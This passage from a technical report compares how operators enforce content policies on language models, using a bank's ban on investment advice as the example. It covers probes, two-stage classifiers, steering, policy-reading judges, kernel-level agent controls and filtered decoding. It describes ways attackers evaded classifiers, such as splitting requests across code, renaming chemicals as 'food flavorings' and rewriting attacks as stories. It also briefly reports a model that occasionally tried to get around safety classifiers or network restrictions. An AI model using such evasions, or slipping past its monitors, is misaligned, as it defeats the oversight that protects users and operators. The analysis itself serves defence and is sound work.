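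The scores would also mean less, because a judge that agrees with a human on whether a reply helps with a crime may disagree with the bank's lawyers on whether "many people your age choose a balanced fund" is advice. The control experiments used only open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and prompting improved markedly between the two sizes of Gemma in AxBench. On a much larger commercial model, the system prompt might do better against every alternative than these figures suggest.

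The bank can run the comparison itself. It would start with the rule in the system prompt, which costs almost nothing, then add DPO, conditional steering and blocking, first separately and then together. Each test would use the same requests for advice and the same permitted questions. People who know the rule should label at least a sample of the replies. The bank should repeat the test after every fine-tuning, since a harmless update to one of Guan and colleagues' models raised the attack success rate from 7% to 87%.

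## How deployed systems enforce content policies

In their published accounts, companies that run chatbots for millions of people mostly describe classifiers and probes that detect requests covered by a content policy and then block them or pass them to another model. One of Anthropic's accounts also mentions steering vectors.

### Steering vectors in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with restrictions on several subjects. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model answered instead and the system notified the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which described a different method for requests about building frontier language models. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but safeguards would limit its effectiveness through methods such as prompt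 modification, steering vectors, or a light form of fine-tuning, without the user being aware. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic has named steering as a possible way to apply a usage rule, but this is weak evidence that steering can enforce one. It introduced steering with "such as," so it may have used a different method. The aim was also to make answers less useful, which is easier than producing a prescribed response because almost any damage to the answer counts as success. The system had to detect the covered requests first, so steering could only have been the second step of the control.

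Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard after about two days. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers accused the company of secret sabotage and that Anthropic apologised. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) describes a classifier that visibly routes the request to an Opus model, as it does for the other subjects.

*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the reason Anthropic's developer account gave for first making the safeguards invisible. The account said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly. Invisibility is an advantage of steering because an attacker who never gets a refusal has less to learn from. But it also makes false alarms harder to find, because a user who gets a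 weakened answer by mistake sees no error to report.

Anthropic also uses steering in testing. The Opus 4.6 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that suppressing the model's internal representation of being evaluated modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. Steering suits testing because a tester only needs a change in average behaviour.

The accounts of Google's and OpenAI's safeguards discussed below describe detection, not steering. They don't rule out that either company also uses it.

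### Production probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash and examined only the user's input. Its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

1. While the model reads the prompt, the software takes each token's activation at a middle layer.
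2. A small neural network converts each activation into scores and weights.
3. The software computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.
4. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system can apply a safeguard instead of simply answering.

The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on separate validation data. They weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. These weights make the operator's priorities explicit, unlike the F1 score used in Lee and colleagues' conditional steering.

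The table shows error rates in percent for a simple probe that averages over all tokens, the probe the researchers selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a judge with written instructions.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wrongly flagged* | | | |
| Ordinary requests, short | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary requests, very long | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
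| Harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless security conversations | 8.2 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| *Missed* | | | |
| Attacks, short | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks, very long | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks with known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The averaging probe failed almost completely on very long prompts, because a short request hardly affects the average. Using the highest-scoring window instead avoids this problem, but longer prompts then have more chances to produce a false positive. One probe that used the highest single-token score flagged 44% of long ordinary prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources.

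The selected probe had a 3% miss rate on long prompts, which is a good result because it saw none in training. It missed a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns, although its training data included such attacks. It missed more than 40% of attacks when another Gemini model rewrote each one as a story, in a single attempt and without feedback from the probe. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

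In the paper's main table, one of its probes has a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash, although the text says that this probe outperforms all the language models. The stronger argument for the probe is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

Low cost matters because attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are attacks. At the error rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch 91 of them but also flag about 7,000 ordinary requests. Only one flag in 78 would be correct, so blocking on the probe alone would mostly affect innocent users. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade that passes requests the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. A cascade at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, though the error bars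 are wide.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's system also checks the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations while Claude writes and keeps a running average of its scores. If the average passes a threshold, a second model, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the prompt together with the reply so far. The final score is

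final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and the system refuses if this is too high.

The second model needs both the prompt and the output because attackers had found ways to make each look harmless on its own. Some scattered a request across the functions of a computer program and told Claude to reassemble it. Others had Claude refer to dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", which an output classifier can't interpret without the prompt. Two attacks of this type also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

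Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on a month of real traffic in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe, which is the first stage, escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe can tolerate many false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything.

Paid testers then made about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious vulnerability, defined as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions, and no attack that worked on all eight. An older system had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The newer system's rate is lower, but one success is too few to prove an improvement. If both systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 successes was against the newer system. Expert testers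 outside the paid programme found attacks on an intermediate version that worked on all the questions, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

Anthropic seems to have kept this design. According to the security company NeuralTrust, Claude Opus 5 applies its cybersecurity rule with a probe that escalates to a trained classifier. The rule permits searching for vulnerabilities in source code but forbids it in compiled programs, which is the kind of exception a bank's rule on investment advice needs. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that safety classifiers triggered on one benchmark 5% of the time, down from 42%, with little change in measures of robustness. Developers can thus adjust such a boundary considerably, but over-blocking can be extensive before they do.

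### Models that read the written policy

Unlike a probe, which learns a rule from labelled examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy from the operator, along with the text to be judged. The model compares the two and returns a verdict, and the operator's software determines how to act on it. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash in much the same way, prompting it with fixed instructions followed by the user's request.

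The main advantage of using a general language model is that the bank can change a rule by editing a sentence, although Sadhu and colleagues' results suggest that the model's verdicts may not change to match. A general language model may also handle unfamiliar wording better. In Kramár and colleagues' tests on attacks rewritten as stories, Flash missed about half as many as the selected probe did.

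The design has drawbacks besides the computation it requires. Flash wrongly flagged one in seven harmless security questions, about twice the probe's rate. The judge's size also matters, since the smaller Flash Lite missed 55% of attacks in very long prompts. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions without a significant improvement, so rewriting a policy may not fix a judge's errors. Their judge also returned only a verdict, so an operator can't make such a judge slightly stricter by moving a threshold, as with a probe.

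An operator can save computation by running the judge only on messages selected by a faster model. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system of this kind at OpenAI, where a lightweight classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology and a more compute-intensive one examines only what passes. The first stage only needs to recognise the topic, so an inability to tell advice from explanation does little harm there, although it is a serious flaw in a trigger for steering.

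Anthropic's classifiers also start from a written "constitution" that describes forbidden and permitted content. But a language model uses the constitution to generate training examples, so the classifiers learn the rules during training. When the rules change, Anthropic has to generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

### Probes for a company's own rules

Few companies have Anthropic's resources, and a company such as a bank needs rules on subjects other than weapons. *AASE* (2026) proposes Activation Policy Compliance, which uses small probes for rules that a company sets itself. The probes learn from pairs of contrasting examples, chosen so that differences in topic and style cancel out.

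On three company policies, the probes had AUCs between 0.97 and 1.00. AUC is the chance that a random violation scores higher than a random permitted text, and a probe with a high AUC can still make many errors. If the scores of violations and permitted texts follow normal distributions with equal spread, a probe with an AUC of 0.97 catches only 63% of violations when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of permitted texts. Catching 95% would mean wrongly flagging about 15% of permitted texts. Even with an AUC of 0.995, which rounds to 1.00, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of permitted texts would miss 9% of violations.

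*AASE* also reports that the average scores of the two groups in Gemma 2 9B were 7.2 standard deviations apart. If the distributions were normal, a threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify fewer than two in 10,000 cases in each group. But that estimate depends on the extreme tails, where unusual wordings lie. To confirm it, the bank would need about 19,000 independent tests from each group without an error.

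*AASE* reports a detection rate of 88% for its probes and 50% for Llama Guard 3, a text classifier. The probes took 33 milliseconds, compared with 306 for Llama Guard 3. The paper also reports that the probes' higher detection rate comes with more false alarms, so the two detection rates are a fair comparison only if both systems have the same false-alarm rate. *AASE* shows that company rules can be separable in a model's activations, but whether a probe is accurate enough for a particular rule depends on how closely the permitted test cases resemble violations.

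### Rules that a program can check exactly

A program can check some rules with certainty, such as a ban on a certain string, a required output format or a ban on deleting files in a certain folder. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules of the last kind on AI agents, which are models that run commands and edit files. It works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every file and network operation has to pass through.

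One rule in the study prohibits sending data read from a certain file over the network. When a process reads the file, ActPlane labels the process, and the label spreads to every file the process writes and every process it starts. If a labelled process tries to open a network connection, the kernel blocks the attempt before the connection is made. The rule is almost the same as Schneider's example of an enforceable policy, which bans sending messages after reading a file.

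ActPlane guarantees that it checks every event it is set up to observe, and that an agent can't weaken rules loaded before the agent started. This guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the kernel. It also covers only the operation that a rule names, so a rule against running `git` doesn't stop an agent that writes its own version of it. ActPlane can stop an agent either before an operation or by ending the process afterwards, which may be too late to save a deleted file.

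To find out how many rules suit this treatment, Zheng and colleagues collected 1,361 instructions to coding agents from 64 popular software projects.

| What the check needs | Example | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|
| A judgment about meaning | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| The contents of a file | Prefer one keyword over another | 38% |
| A single operation | Never push to the main branch | 29% |
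| The history of operations | Run the tests before committing | 16% |

ActPlane can check the last two groups, which make up 45% of the rules. A chatbot that only writes text would probably have a much larger share of its rules in the first group.

Even exact checks depend on translating the rule correctly. A language model translated all 607 suitable rules into ActPlane's notation, but a translated rule that runs may still have the wrong meaning. For example, "Run the tests" doesn't specify which command runs them. In a trial with 38 rules and 190 recorded situations, ActPlane detected only 77% of violations, mainly because some translations were too narrow. Translations that were too broad caused 17 of its 18 false alarms. After the translator revised its rules using the missed cases, detection rose to 95%, but the researchers measured this on the same cases.

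ActPlane still reached the right outcome in 76% of situations, compared with 48% for a language model that judged each action against the rule. The judge's results also varied much more when the researchers replaced the underlying model. This supports using a program to enforce a rule wherever that is possible.

The bank can enforce parts of its policy exactly. It can deny the assistant access to the function that places orders, and it can use ordinary code to reject any reply that contains a full account number. It could also ban the phrase "you should buy", but a program that enforced this ban perfectly would still pass "people like you usually choose our balanced fund", which is also a recommendation the bank means to prohibit.

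### Filtering tokens by their predicted safety

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control between steering and blocking. It filters the candidates for each next token and leaves the model's activations unchanged. For each candidate, it estimates a value, the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the ordinary model continues from there. It then removes every candidate whose value is below a threshold and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

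Suppose the bank's assistant is about to write one of three words.

| Next word | Probability | Value V | After filtering at c = 0.5 | After reweighting by e^(4V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Funds" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.74 |
| "Many" | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.24 |
| "Buy" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.015 |

The last column shows an older approach that multiplies each probability by a factor depending on V. Like steering, it changes the probability of the risky word but leaves the word possible, whereas the filter makes it impossible.

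If the values are exact and at least one token always passes, the filter guarantees that every answer is safe with probability at least c, whatever the prompt. This is the strongest of the four claims people make for steering.

A second theorem limits unnecessary interventions, which are cases where the filter would interrupt an answer that would have been safe anyway:

P(interruption, given a safe answer) ≤ c/(1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

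Here p is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely, and the average is over prompts, weighted towards those that tend to get safe answers. The proof uses the fact that, among answers that end safely, the ratio (1 − V)/V does not rise on average from one token to the next. A standard inequality then limits the chance that the ratio ever exceeds a given level.

If p is 0.99 for every prompt, the filter at c = 0.5 interrupts at most 1% of safe answers. At c = 0.9 the limit is about 9%. To bring violations down to 0.3%, the bank would need c = 0.997. At that value the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it no longer restricts needless interruptions.

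In practice nobody knows the exact values, and a learned classifier has to estimate them, so neither theorem holds as stated. Einbinder and colleagues restore the second one with conformal risk control, a method that tunes the threshold on held-out examples. With 999 safe answers and a limit of 5%, the standard formula allows the filter to interrupt at most 49 of them. The guarantee applies on average to new prompts from the same distribution, and it limits only how often the filter interrupts safe answers. A limit on how often unsafe answers get through, which a content policy needs most, still depends on the exact values.

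### Whether a separate block is any better

Training, system prompts, probes and policy-reading judges all make errors at rates that depend on the inputs, so it seems unfair to hold steering to a higher standard for any rule that depends on meaning. The selected Gemini probe missed 42% of attacks rewritten as stories. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 called breaking its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Within weeks, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

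A separate block is still easier to manage than a constant vector because, unlike the vector, it makes a decision that software can record. When Fable 5's classifiers block an API request, the response includes a reason and a category, according to Anthropic. The bank could review a sample of blocked messages for false alarms and a sample of the others for misses. Monitoring also makes it possible to count rare events. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 that the model occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions during internal use, with a frequency under 0.01%.

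The operator can also calibrate a blocking threshold without generating new text. Because the monitor doesn't alter the reply, the bank can record 10,000 exchanges, have people label them once, and compute the errors at every possible threshold. This makes a shadow test like Anthropic's possible. By contrast, changing the steering strength changes the replies, so people have to label the new ones.

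Conditional steering shares some of these advantages, since its trigger also makes a decision that software can log and that operators can adjust with a threshold. But a steered model still writes the reply, and it may comply with a prohibited request despite the vector. A block withholds the reply and can replace it with text that the bank's lawyers approved in advance, including the offer of an appointment. That text follows the policy exactly, although the system may still miss some violations.

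Blocking a reply only works if it happens before the customer reads the forbidden part. If the system displays each word as the model writes it, it can stop a recommendation halfway, but the customer will already have seen the first half. The bank could hold each reply until the check is complete, which would add a short delay.

A separate component is also easier to test. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that testing controls one at a time locates weaknesses more precisely, while testing them together can reveal failures that appear only in combination. An operator who adds steering in front of a monitor especially needs to test the two together, because the monitor's thresholds were set using unsteered activations and replies, and the steering vector changes both.
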